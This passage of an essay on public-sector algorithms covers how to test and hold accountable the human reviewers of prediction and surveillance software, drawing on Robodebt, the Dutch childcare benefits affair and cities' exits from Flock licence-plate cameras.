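The second step of Green's argument is the most open to challenge. Green acknowledges that call workers in Allegheny County overrode many faulty scores, and the later bail trial in Dane County found that judges' overrides, taken together, were useful. The evidence supports a weaker premise, that an agency cannot assume its reviewers are effective. This premise shows that an untested reviewer gives false assurance, but not that every reviewer does. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* similarly defends oversight as a necessary safeguard but criticises the current approach for doubtful assumptions about people's judgement, their access to information and the responsibility of institutions.

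Another reply is that officials without software also make biased and careless decisions. If agencies have to test only the algorithm, a bad existing practice may survive because nobody examines it. Green answers that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still reform its work in other ways. That depends on what alternatives the agency has. An office that cannot afford more staff may have to choose between a flawed score and its officials' own guesses, and it should test both.

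### Putting the burden of proof on the agency

Green does not want to remove reviewers and let algorithms run alone. The proposal is to replace human oversight with "institutional oversight" as the main safeguard for high-stakes decisions. An agency would have to justify a system in writing before using it. Some uses would be ruled out however accurate the software was, and Green puts police face recognition among them. For the rest, the role of the software would depend on how far the decision needs individual discretion and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

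| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with software only where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only software | Mainly or only people, with software only where research shows a benefit |

An algorithm is trustworthy in this sense if it has passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness for the task and outsiders can inspect its code, training data and development. The standard is stricter when the stakes are higher. Poland's profile for job seekers would have belonged at the top right, because its formula was poorly founded and finding suitable help for someone requires discretion. On this view, the ministry should not have used the score at all.

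An agency that wants people and software to work together must show that the combination works. Green suggests starting with cheap laboratory experiments with lay people to find problems and test remedies, then running experiments with the officials who would use the software. The agency must also plan how to monitor reviewers after launch, for example by checking their overrides for racial disparities. Until the agency produces evidence, the assumption is that its reviewers are ineffective.

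The public or an elected body must then approve the agency's report. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology. The departments publish a report on the technology's uses and effects, and the council discusses the report at an open meeting before voting. State and federal agencies could use the "notice-and-comment" procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments and explains how the final rule responds to them.

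Laux supports this approach where there are workable benchmarks, such as deaths and injuries avoided. But he warns that people disagree about what counts as protecting fundamental rights, so a written justification can create an illusion of certainty. Public approval through a council vote cannot replace legal rights, because a majority may approve the surveillance of an unpopular minority.

### Overseeing the overseers

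Laux proposes designing institutions around distrust of their reviewers. He calls people whose judgement can change the original decision, such as caseworkers, first-degree overseers. Second-degree overseers, such as auditors and appeal bodies, examine or correct decisions afterwards, and so act as a check on caseworkers.

Second-degree overseers can also lack skill or have bad incentives. An auditor who hopes for another contract, for example, has a reason to be lenient. Laux suggests rotating auditors, though he accepts that rotation gives them less time to gain experience with a system.

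*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight by task into at least three layers. Real-time overseers correct individual outputs before they cause harm. Systemic overseers look for patterns across many cases and can have the software retrained or the work reorganised. Compliance overseers enforce laws and contracts. In Virginia, the officer who checks a plate-reader alert is a real-time overseer, the manager who audits a sample of stops is a systemic overseer, and the state purchasing division that decides which systems agencies may use is a compliance overseer.

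This division helps because some faults show up only across many cases. An officer cannot tell from one alert that a camera misreads plates from a neighbouring state ten times as often as local ones, but a manager with a month of records can. Officers also see things that are never recorded, so reviewers at each level need a way to warn the others.

Gaube and colleagues also provide a template for documenting who monitors what and who can intervene. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the work to the other. The template can therefore reveal design faults on paper, but the researchers did not measure whether extra layers of oversight reduce harm.

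### Checklists and override rates

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways to check oversight under the AI Act. One is a checklist, which an auditor uses to confirm that reviewers have had training, know about automation bias and have a stop button. The other is an empirical test of whether reviewers notice and correct wrong outputs. Checklists are easy to use, but an office can pass one even if its reviewers catch nothing. Laux gives the example of an employer who hands a reviewer two sheets of paper about bias and errors and records that the reviewer has received instructions. Someone has to test the reviewer afterwards to learn whether the instructions work.

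Tests of human review need time and people trained in research methods, and a result from one office may not apply to another. Langer and colleagues suggest combining tests with checklists, for instance by testing reviewers where a checklist gives no clear answer. They also warn that without concrete standards, an organisation can defend almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible one. An office should therefore decide what result would count as failure before it starts testing.

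Many organisations already have one number to hand, the share of outputs that reviewers override. Some official guidance treats a very low rate as a sign that a decision is in effect fully automated. But the rate does not reveal which outputs the reviewers changed. Suppose a system gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, and two teams each override 50 outputs:

| | Wrong outputs corrected | Right outputs spoiled | Override rate | Correct decisions after review |
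|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 45 | 5 | 5% | 94% |
| Team B | 5 | 45 | 5% | 86% |

An office could expect Team B's result if it reversed 5% of cases at random. A manager who saw only the override rates could not tell the teams apart. A minimum override rate would make matters worse, because staff could meet it by reversing correct decisions.

Green adds that if an agency expects staff to override an algorithm often because it does not trust the results, it should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

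### People alone, software alone and both together

The most direct way to measure the effect of review is to compare the decisions of staff alone, the software alone, and staff who see the software's output. An office takes closed cases whose correct answers it knows, divides them at random into three groups, and has each group decided in one of these ways. It then compares the number and kinds of errors.

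Suppose staff alone are right in 70% of cases, the software alone in 80%, and staff using the software in 77%. If the law requires an official to decide, introducing the software raises accuracy by seven percentage points. If the software could lawfully decide alone, the changes staff make to its results lower accuracy by three points, and the office would need another reason to keep human review, such as giving people a hearing.

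Wilson and colleagues cite an analysis by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. Human review that helps today may therefore do harm after the supplier improves the software, so an office should repeat the comparison after major updates.

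The reviewer's purpose determines how demanding the comparison should be. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and "synergy", where people and software together do better than either alone. An office that keeps staff only to take over during breakdowns does not need to show synergy, but it should not claim that they catch errors in everyday decisions.

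### Logging reasons and repeating reviews

A log can show how the software influenced a decision if the reviewer records a provisional view, then sees the output, and then records the final decision with a short reason. Green cites evidence that making a preliminary decision can also improve the final one. The log should include reasons for agreeing with the software too, because the errors that get through are in those cases. Once the correct answer is known, the office can count how often reviewers switched from a right view to a wrong one after seeing the output, and how often they did the reverse. The written reasons are weaker evidence than the two recorded views, because people can invent a reason after they have decided.

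In a blind second review, someone else decides the same case without seeing the software's output or the first reviewer's decision. The office should draw a random sample from all closed cases, including those where the reviewer accepted the output, and ask a third person to settle disagreements. Even a high rate of agreement may mean little, because two careless reviewers who each approve 90% of cases at random will agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Two careful reviewers can also agree because they share a mistaken belief. Blind review measures consistency well, but it measures accuracy only if the second reviewer has better evidence or more time.

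### Planting errors

Testers can also create errors, so that they know the right answer in advance. Airport security has long done this with threat image projection software, which inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who flags the bag learns that the threat was artificial, and one who misses it also gets a message. Managers can then estimate how many threats screeners detect, which they couldn't do using real bombs because those are far too rare.

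An office could adapt the method in six steps:

1. Choose the errors that matter, such as an income counted twice, two people's files merged into one, or a face match to a lookalike.
2. Prepare realistic cases that contain these errors, and similar cases in which the output is right.
3. Mix both kinds into the ordinary queue. Reviewers should know that tests take place, but not which cases are tests.
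4. Intercept every test case before it takes effect, so that nobody loses a payment or gets stopped.
5. Count the errors that reviewers catch and the right outputs that they reject.
6. Tell reviewers the results, and find out why they missed what they missed.

Gaube and colleagues' account of monitoring can help with the last step. They ask whether reviewers had the relevant information, noticed it and interpreted it correctly. If the duplicated income appeared on a screen that reviewers could not open, the office needs to change the software. If it was on the first page and nobody noticed it, the cause may be the layout or the pace of work.

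The same tests can measure how pressure to work quickly affects review. An office could give randomly chosen teams different daily targets, plant the same errors in their cases and compare how many each team misses. Gaube and colleagues list productivity targets that reward quick acceptance among the threats to effective oversight, and this comparison would measure the effect of a particular target. The deploying body has to run it, because the supplier does not set the workload. Laux and Ruschemeier criticise the AI Act for making suppliers responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, when the causes also include motivation and working conditions, which the deploying body controls.

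Planted errors work best when everyone can agree on the right answer. A bomb in a suitcase is plainly a threat, but it is often harder to say whether an output is unfair. Laux describes hiring software whose designer requires it to select the less successful sex at no less than 80% of the other's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the software picks four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which breaks the rule, but a manager might reasonably consider the result fair. If testers planted this case, they would be measuring whether reviewers share the designer's idea of fairness. Forecasts pose a similar problem, since nobody knows in advance whether a particular defendant will reoffend, but testers can still plant factual mistakes in the records behind the forecast.

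### What 42 out of 60 shows

Suppose testers plant 60 errors over several weeks and reviewers catch 42 of them, or 70%. Another 60 errors would probably give a slightly different figure. A standard formula, the score interval, gives a range of plausible values for the underlying catch rate:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate of 0.70, n is the 60 planted errors, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 57% to 80%. If testers repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true rate.

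The office can conclude that its reviewers catch more than half of such errors, and it can reject a claim that they catch 90%. It cannot promise a catch rate of at least 60%, because the interval extends below that. If last year's test of the same size gave 65%, the office could not call this year's 70% an improvement. With 240 planted errors and the same 70% result, the interval would narrow to about 64% to 75%.

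The test is even less precise for individual reviewers. If ten reviewers each received six planted errors, one who caught four would have an interval from about 30% to 90%, which is too wide to justify discipline. The formula also assumes that the errors are independent trials. If one exhausted reviewer handled half of the test cases, the uncertainty about the team would be greater than the interval indicates.

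The result applies only to errors like the planted ones. Testers may choose mistakes that are easier to spot than real ones. They may also plant so many that reviewers catch a larger share than they normally would, because people tend to miss things more often when they are rare. If the planted errors are realistic, and the system makes 500 errors in 10,000 outputs, reviewers would let through roughly 100 to 215 of them. The office needs to estimate the system's total number of errors separately, for instance from blind reviews of a random sample.

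A catch rate also does not count the right outputs that reviewers reject. Suppose reviewers caught 70% of the wrong outputs in the test but rejected 54 of the 540 right ones, or 10%. If the system is right 90% of the time, then in 1,000 ordinary cases they would correct 70 decisions and spoil 90, lowering accuracy from 90% to 88%. Even a catch rate of 80% would not be enough to prevent a loss. To improve accuracy, reviewers would have to override wrong outputs at more than nine times the rate of right ones, and here the ratio is seven. An office that kept the review because the errors it corrected were more harmful than those it introduced would have to argue for that openly. Even a perfect catch rate would not show that the system should exist.

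### Who checks the checkers?

The auditors who test reviewers are fallible too, but they don't need an endless series of auditors above them, because a check can be useful without being certain. If reviewers miss 30% of errors and a second, independent check of every case misses 40%, only 12% get past both. The benefit shrinks if both checks fail on the same hard cases, and in the worst case the second check adds nothing. Adding a different kind of check therefore helps more than adding another person to do the same job.

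Testing a reviewer is also easier than reviewing a file, because a tester who planted a mistake only has to see whether the reviewer found it, while the reviewer has to work out whether an unfamiliar file contains one. If the office publishes its test design and anonymised results, outsiders can repeat the calculation without belonging to a higher layer of review.

In practice, the chain of checks ends with courts and elected bodies. They make mistakes too, but people can appeal a judgment or vote out a council. An office should also stop adding checks when the next one would cost more than the harm it is likely to prevent.

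### The people whom the system scores or watches

People often know things about their own cases that no reviewer does. A driver knows that the police returned their stolen car last week, and a job seeker knows that the real obstacle to work is having no address. Yet, as Wilson and colleagues point out, people rarely use the phrase "in the loop" to describe those affected by a decision.

Complaints and appeals bring in some of this knowledge, but they are a poor measure of how well review works. Green notes that a right to human review after a decision puts the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to use that right. Appeals also reveal only errors that hurt the person affected, since a household that receives too much money has little reason to complain. Most drivers who pass a plate reader never learn that police searched for their records.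 A low number of complaints may therefore mean that the system works well, or that few people know about it.

An office could get better evidence by paying a random sample of the people it scores to check their own files for mistakes. The sample would include people who would never have appealed. This would be harder with covert surveillance, where telling a suspect could ruin an investigation, so an independent inspector would have to check those files instead.

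The people affected should also help decide what counts as an error. Officials who design a test may think first of fraud that reviewers missed, while recipients may care more about payments stopped without reason. The planted cases should include both kinds of error. People who object to the whole system need a say before an agency adopts it, through a process like the one in Cambridge, because correcting their files would not answer their objection.

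## Who answers for a joint decision

A household that finds a mistake in its file still needs someone to answer for it. The designer chose the formula, a manager set the threshold and a reviewer accepted the output, so each can blame the others. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, offers a way to tell whether anyone has to answer. He defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify their conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a minister, a parliament, a court, an auditor or a journalist.

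Bovens includes consequences because an official who has no chance of facing any is only giving out information. The consequences need not be formal punishments, and the forum need not impose them itself. Many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone, but they can expose bad administration and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister.

Several related words are easy to confuse with accountability. *Responsibility* alone has three meanings, which the handbook chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) separates as causal, moral and role responsibility. Suppose that police in Virginia stop a driver because a recovered car is still on the hot list:

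| Term | Meaning | In the wrongful stop |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Contributing to the result | The clerk who left the car on the list; the officer who stopped it |
| Moral responsibility | Being a fair candidate for blame or praise | The clerk, if careless; the officer, if they skipped a required check |
| Role responsibility | Having a duty that comes with a post | Whoever must keep the list up to date |
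| Liability | Having a legal duty to pay or accept a penalty | The agency, if a court awards damages |
| Transparency | Making information available | The agency's yearly figures on stops |
| Accountability | Having to explain oneself to a forum that can judge and act | The police chief, before a council that can end the programme |

The agency could pay damages without any official explaining what went wrong, so liability can exist without accountability. Transparency can also exist without accountability. Bovens calls open government an important prerequisite for accountability, but publishing figures achieves little if no particular body examines them.

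Even a determined forum may struggle to find the right person to question. Bovens calls this "the problem of many hands" and describes four ways to deal with it. A forum can hold to account the organisation itself, its most senior official, any member on behalf of all, or each person for their own contribution. He considers the last the fairest, but it requires the forum to find out who did what.

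### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that people cannot fairly blame anyone for what some machines do. Normally, the operating manual describes what a machine will do, so operators answer for using it as specified, and the manufacturer answers if it does something else. This division no longer works when a machine keeps learning after its release. Matthias gives the example of a lift system that adapts to traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and the building's owner did nothing wrong.

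Applied to a prediction system, the argument runs as follows:

1. It is fair to blame someone for a harm only if they had control and could foresee it.
2. The reviewer had neither.
3. The designer had neither.
4. Nobody else had both.
5. So nobody is fairly to blame.

The fourth premise is easy to overlook. Matthias discusses manufacturers, programmers and operators, but in a public body the software's operator is rarely the person who decided to adopt it.

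The handbook chapter argues against the first premise by pointing to an earlier choice, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do with the drunk driver. Someone who knows they have epilepsy, drives anyway and injures a cyclist during a seizure is still responsible for taking the risk. Similarly, a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon knows what kinds of accident can happen, though not when or where.

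Matthias anticipates part of this reply. He grants that a manufacturer may know how often its lifts perform well, but says that this statistic does not rule out errors and so does not settle who is responsible when one occurs. His answer is weaker for a public body that handles cases in bulk. If a welfare office knows that 1% of its 100,000 outputs will be wrong, it can expect to harm about 1,000 people, even though it cannot name them in advance. It can then decide whether that number is acceptable and what help to offer those people.

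Whether the second premise holds depends on the workplace. It is plausible for a Polish counsellor with five minutes per job seeker, but false for an American bail judge who has independent information and can reject a score. Whether the third premise holds depends on the software. The designers of the French family-benefit score froze its formula, so they can predict the score for any file. Matthias himself says that programmers lose control gradually, and that the rules inside older expert systems can still be inspected and corrected.

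Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that bureaucracies can produce responsibility gaps even with software that does not learn, and they distinguish four kinds. In a *culpability gap*, everyone has a legitimate excuse. In a *moral accountability gap*, people cannot explain their own decisions to each other, as when a doctor cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis. A *public accountability gap* arises when discretion moves from officials to data analysts, often at private companies, whose work is harder for citizens to scrutinise. An *active responsibility gap* exists when designers and managers fail to recognise or act on their duty to prevent harm. Better technical explanations might help the doctor explain a diagnosis, but they would not give managers a reason to act on that duty.

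The fourth premise is the weakest. In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) imagines an automated car factory that runs only after a person presses a button. If a part is missing and the robots improvise, they are still carrying out a process that a person started. Calderonio accepts that holding this person entirely responsible for the improvised car may be too much. The button is also a misleading picture of a public agency, where a clerk may start the software every morning on someone else's orders. The more important decisions are to adopt the system and to keep it running. The second often carries more blame, because by then managers have learned from complaints and test results what the system does.

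Some harms may still be nobody's fault. In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) deny that responsibility gaps exist. They accept that a harm can be blameless, but hold that any blame falls indirectly on designers, manufacturers or regulators. The handbook chapter leaves more room for a gap when nobody could have foreseen the consequences. According to Champagne (2025), the philosopher Peter Königs maintains that the gap exists but is not a problem. One argument for this, which the handbook chapter also makes, is that a programmer can repair the software to prevent a repetition whether or not anyone is punishable, though this works only if the people in charge want the repair.

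A harm for which no one is responsible differs from one whose culprits are hard to identify. The handbook chapter gives the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Belgium in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship's design was poor. Several people were responsible, but it was hard to work out each one's share. An investigation can reduce this kind of uncertainty, but it cannot identify a culprit if no one was responsible.

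### Moral crumple zones and accountability sinks

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. This protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the people inside. Porter, Ryan and Habli warn that keeping a human in the loop, a common answer to the responsibility gap, can turn the nearest operator into a moral crumple zone.

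*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) treats the Uber crash of 2018 as such a case. The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but spent 4.1 seconds misclassifying her because Uber had not programmed it to recognise jaywalkers. It warned the safety driver 0.2 seconds before impact, which is about how long a person takes to react. The driver had been supervising for 19 minutes with nothing else to do, in a company with a poor safety culture. The driver later faced criminal charges, but Uber did not.

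However, the driver was not simply a scapegoat, because US accident investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber also reached a settlement with the victim's family, so it did not escape all consequences, as Chiodo and colleagues suggest. Because a person can deserve some blame and still receive too much, Elish's idea is most useful for comparing each person's share of the consequences with their share of control.

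In an accountability sink, by contrast, no person takes the blame. The economist Dan Davies introduced the term in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024) for an arrangement that leaves a decision to a rulebook or procedure, so that complaints cannot reach anyone able to change it. When an airline cancels a flight, for instance, passengers shout at a gate attendant who did not make the policy and cannot depart from it, and the managers who wrote it never hear them. Staff at a benefits counter can be in both positions at once, facing people's anger in person over a decision they cannot change.

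### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and used simple arithmetic. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, compared the income recipients had reported with their tax records. The law based each payment on income in a particular fortnight, but tax records covered longer periods, often a whole year. If recipients did not explain a difference, the department averaged the income in the tax record over the period and treated the average as what they had earned each fortnight.

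Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in one half of a year, and earned nothing and claimed benefits in the other half. Averaging gives A$1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights. The department would conclude that this person had hidden A$13,000 while on benefits and would demand repayment. Anyone who thought about seasonal or casual work could foresee this, so Matthias's argument about unpredictable machines does not apply.

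The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the retired judge Catherine Holmes, reported in 2023 that lawyers at the department in charge of the policy, Social Services, had advised in late 2014 against income averaging because it did not fit the legislation. The minister, Scott Morrison, was told in a briefing in February 2015 that the law would have to change, but the proposal that went to cabinet soon afterwards stated that no change was needed. The commission found that Morrison failed to ask why the advice had changed and allowed cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejected.

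Ministers and the heads of the two departments had several more chances to stop the scheme. In early 2017 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned the head of the Department of Human Services in writing that the scheme was producing false debts. That year Terry Carney, a member of the appeals tribunal, ruled in several cases that an average did not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so few people learned of the rulings. The national ombudsman also investigated, but the commission found that officials had misled that inquiry. In 2018 an outside law firm concluded in a draft opinion that the practice was unlawful, and the Department of Social Services left the opinion in draft.

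Recipients had little chance of reaching any of these people. Early letters omitted the phone number of the team that handled the cases, and recipients had to find old payslips to disprove a debt the department had not established. This was an accountability sink, and ordinary call-centre staff took much of the anger.

The government could not ignore recipients once they took it to court. In November 2019 it conceded a case brought by Deanna Amato with the help of Victoria Legal Aid, and the Federal Court declared that her debt had no legal basis. Days earlier, the government had stopped raising debts on averages alone. By then it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, according to a later Federal Court judgment. It refunded what it had collected and settled a class action.

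Personal consequences came late and were milder. The Royal Commission questioned ministers and senior officials in public. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that twelve current and former officials, including two former department heads, had broken the code of conduct 97 times, but it could not discipline those who had already left. The National Anti-Corruption Commission first declined to investigate six people the Royal Commission had referred to it, then reversed that decision in February 2025. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million, at the expense of taxpayers rather than the officials who ignored the warnings.

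### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

*AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) reports that the Dutch tax administration used a self-learning model from 2013 to 2019 to flag childcare benefit applications that might be fraudulent, and that the model treated dual nationality as a risk factor. The Dutch data protection authority instead described the indicator as whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In either form, the indicator directed suspicion towards families with a migration background.

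The model selected files, but much of the damage came from what people did afterwards and from the legal rules. If parents could not document part of their own contribution to childcare costs, officials often reclaimed the whole year's benefit. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, upheld this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. Some investigations also began without the model. In 2014, for example, officials stopped payments to about 300 parents because their childminding agency was under suspicion.

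The tax administration had received warnings well before it changed course. In March 2017 one of its lawyers, Sandra Palmen, advised in a memo that it had treated parents at that agency wrongly and should compensate them. Managers did not follow the advice, and parliament did not see the memo until 2020. The national ombudsman also called for compensation in August 2017. Senior officials could have stopped the recoveries, and ministers could have ordered them to. Parliament could have softened the law, and the judges could have interpreted it less harshly, as they eventually did.

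A parliamentary committee questioned officials, ministers and the prime minister, Mark Rutte, in November 2020. Its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, concluded that the treatment of parents had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and also criticised parliament and the courts. According to Frimpong, about 26,000 families were wrongly accused of fraud, many of whom had to repay tens of thousands of euros.

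The whole cabinet resigned in January 2021, which Bovens would call hierarchical accountability, since those at the top took the blame for their officials. The resignation had limited practical effect, because Rutte returned as prime minister of a new government a year later. The public prosecutor decided not to prosecute the tax administration, partly because organs of the Dutch state are immune from criminal prosecution, although Bovens noted in 2007 that local public bodies can be held criminally liable. The data protection authority fined the administration €2.75 million, but this only moved public money from one part of the state to another.

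The affair continued for the families after the model was withdrawn. Frimpong reports that youth-protection services removed more than 1,600 children from affected homes, although that figure alone cannot show how many removals the debts caused. In 2021, fewer than half of recognised victims had received compensation. Frimpong uses the term "accountability debris" for responsibility that, as in this case, remains unsettled after an agency withdraws a system. In December 2024, Palmen, whose advice had been ignored by managers, became the minister of state in charge of compensation.

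Blokker (2026), in *Algorithmic Governance, the Dutch Childcare Allowance Scandal*, stresses the importance of legal mobilisation, in which people use the law collectively to force change. Both affairs support this. Officials in each country had the knowledge and power that Matthias argues are missing, but they acted only after lawyers, journalists and victims brought the matter before a forum that could impose consequences.

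### Does a larger human role blur responsibility?

Giving reviewers a larger part in a decision may make it harder to say who caused the result. Chiodo and colleagues examine this problem with a concept from computability theory, the study of what machines can calculate. An *oracle machine* is a program that pauses at certain points, puts a question to an outside source and continues with the answer. In their model, the outside source is a person. A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different outputs. The person can also stop the program, but a stop does not count as an output. This gives three arrangements:

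| Arrangement | What the person does | Term in computability theory | Planning a car journey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Lets the program finish or stops it | Total function | Accepts or rejects one route |
| Endpoint action | Answers one real query, and the answer is the output | Many-one reduction | Chooses among several routes |
| Involved interaction | Answers more than one real query, possibly without limit | Turing reduction | Helps set the destination, stops and type of route |

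"Trivial" here describes the person's effect on the calculation, not the importance of the job. An officer who can only accept or reject a plate-reader alert fits this category, though a rejection may still spare a driver a wrongful stop. Chiodo and colleagues argue that European data protection law is too vague about which arrangement it requires, and that lawmakers should favour involved interaction.

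They also claim that this choice involves an unavoidable trade-off. Each real query reveals something about what the software is doing, so a long exchange breaks one large black box into several smaller ones and makes the result easier to explain. But it also mixes the contributions of person and machine, which makes it harder for a court to tell which step caused the harm. With endpoint action, the person's contribution is clear, but the software's reasoning remains hidden.

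Chiodo and colleagues argue for this trade-off informally, without deriving it from their definitions. Poland's profiling of job seekers supports it only in part. Counsellors gave many answers, which made their role an involved interaction, and job seekers could not tell whether a bad profile came from the counsellor or the formula, mainly because they could not see the answers. With a full record, an auditor could have removed one answer and added up the points again. For example, if someone scored 60 and a disputed answer contributed 4 points, the total without it would be 56, which would show that this answer alone had put the person in the third profile.

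The test is harder when each question depends on the previous answer. If the auditor changes the third answer, the software may ask a fourth question that the official never saw, and nobody knows how the official would have answered it. Even twenty yes-or-no questions allow more than a million combinations of answers. Some systems therefore do face the trade-off, but those that use a simple formula and keep good records can largely avoid it. Knowing which step changed the result also does not establish who was at fault, since an official may have answered truthfully.

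A court can divide damages among several parties even when nobody can separate their contributions to the harm. Chiodo and colleagues point to British cases about workers who developed mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, after several employers exposed them to asbestos. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it had caused. Within months, Parliament changed this rule for mesothelioma so that a victim could claim the full amount from any one of the employers. The choice between these rules would also matter to someone harmed by a faulty automated system, because under the proportional rule a victim loses the supplier's share if the supplier goes bankrupt.

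### Records that let a forum ask questions

Each forum in the Australian and Dutch affairs depended on documents, and some of those documents reached it years late. To hold people to account for a prediction or surveillance system, a forum needs at least these records:

| Record | What the forum can find out |
|---|---|
| The software version and weights behind each output | Whether a fault came from the design, an update or the data |
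| Each threshold, with its date and the name of whoever approved it | Who decided how many people the system would flag |
| Each search, with the user, the reason and a case number | Whether an official looked someone up without a lawful purpose |
| Reviewers' acceptances and overrides, with reasons | What the reviewer knew and could have done |
| Each warning or request to stop, with its recipient and the reply | Who knew of a problem, when they knew and what they did |

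Agencies are most likely to neglect the last record, although it would have mattered most in both affairs. If managers had been required to answer Palmen's memo in writing and copy the ombudsman, they could not have ignored it quietly. In the United States, audits of search logs have already led some cities to drop their plate cameras.

Agencies must also keep the records long enough. The AI Act's six-month minimum for logs would be far too short for a case like Robodebt, where more than eight years passed between the first legal advice and the Royal Commission's report. Longer storage reduces privacy if the logs reveal where people went or what benefits they claimed. An agency can limit this harm by deleting the raw data on schedule and keeping only the record of what its officials did.

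### People who do not know that someone watched them

Robodebt's victims received a letter, but a person whom the state watches in secret may never learn of anything to complain about. This is a legal problem because the European Court of Human Rights normally hears only people who can show that a measure affected them. Since 1978 the court has made exceptions for secret surveillance, and it has developed two safeguards. Authorities should notify people afterwards if this would not ruin an investigation, and people should be able to seek redress.

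Kosta argues in *Algorithmic state surveillance* that these safeguards are insufficient when surveillance is algorithmic. Notification suits an operation with a named target and an end date, such as a wiretap, but a camera network that checks every passing car has neither. The police could tell a million drivers that a camera had read their plates, but none of them would learn from this whether an officer later searched for their movements. A traveller whom border guards pull aside may not suspect that a score influenced the decision.

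For these people, accountability cannot depend on a complaint. An independent inspector with access to the search log can pick out searches with no case number or a vague reason and require the officers who made them to explain. If an explanation is inadequate, the inspector can tell the person concerned, who can then take the case to court.

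## What it takes to switch a system off in practice

An inspector who finds unlawful searches can call for an end to a camera programme, and a court or city council can order one, but someone then has to make the cameras stop. The body that deployed a system has the practical ability to switch it off if it can make the system stop and stay stopped. It can have the right to demand a stop but lack this ability, because the supplier may own the equipment, run the software and employ the only people who know how to disable the system.

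Many American cities ran into this problem in 2025 and 2026 when they dropped the licence-plate cameras of Flock Safety, an Atlanta company. Flock sells a subscription under which it installs and owns the cameras, stores the images in the cloud and gives police accounts to search them. The Record's *Flock cameras remained active in two cities* reports that the network has about 90,000 cameras, which feed a database that police forces across the country can search. Flock deletes the images after 30 days by default.

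### Why cities left, and how many

Many of these cities objected more to outsiders' access to the data than to how their own police used it. Evanston, Illinois, ended its contract in August 2025 after a state audit and after Flock admitted it had run a pilot programme with federal users without proper permissions, according to the City of Evanston's *City Deactivates Flock Cameras & Terminates Contract* (2025). Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended its cameras that October. Councillors there had read that immigration authorities had searched Flock's database, and that police had used it to look for a woman who had ended her own pregnancy.

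Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Ohio city workers are covering automated license plate readers with trash bags* that Dayton, Ohio, stopped using its plate readers in May 2026 after finding more than 7,000 immigration-related searches by outside bodies, which city policy prohibited. In Verona, Wisconsin, a council member found 974 searches tagged "federal" in October 2025, months after the city had supposedly cut off federal access. Flock denies having contracts with any federal immigration agency and says its customers control their data.

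Police in several of these cities still wanted plate readers. In Plymouth, a suburb of Minneapolis, police credited the cameras with helping them detain suspects after a drive-by shooting. The mayor cast the only vote to keep them, according to *Plymouth is latest Minnesota city to ditch Flock cameras* (Kelley, 2026).

Secure Justice, an anti-surveillance group in Oakland, counted 214 cities and counties that dropped Flock between 2021 and late August 2026. Ninety of them left in August 2026 alone, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026). Plymouth and others have left since. The group's *Flock Termination Tracker* (Secure Justice) includes suspensions and contracts that cities chose not to renew. It generally dates each entry by the vote or announcement, so it measures decisions to leave rather than how many cameras stopped.

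A separate database from the Institute for Justice (2026), a non-profit law firm, covers every plate-reader supplier but begins in 2025. It listed more than 100 jurisdictions, according to The Signal's *Growing number of cities getting rid of flock cameras* (2026).

Flock told reporters that new city partnerships had outnumbered non-renewals by about ten to one in 2026. Secure Justice counted 165 departures in the first eight months of the year. At that ratio, Flock would have added about 1,650 cities in those months, or about a third of the just over 5,000 communities that it says use its products. Flock may be counting as non-renewals only contracts that ran out, not those that cities cancelled early or suspended.

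### Four senses of "off"

When officials announce that a system is off, they can mean any of four things, and each can happen without the others.

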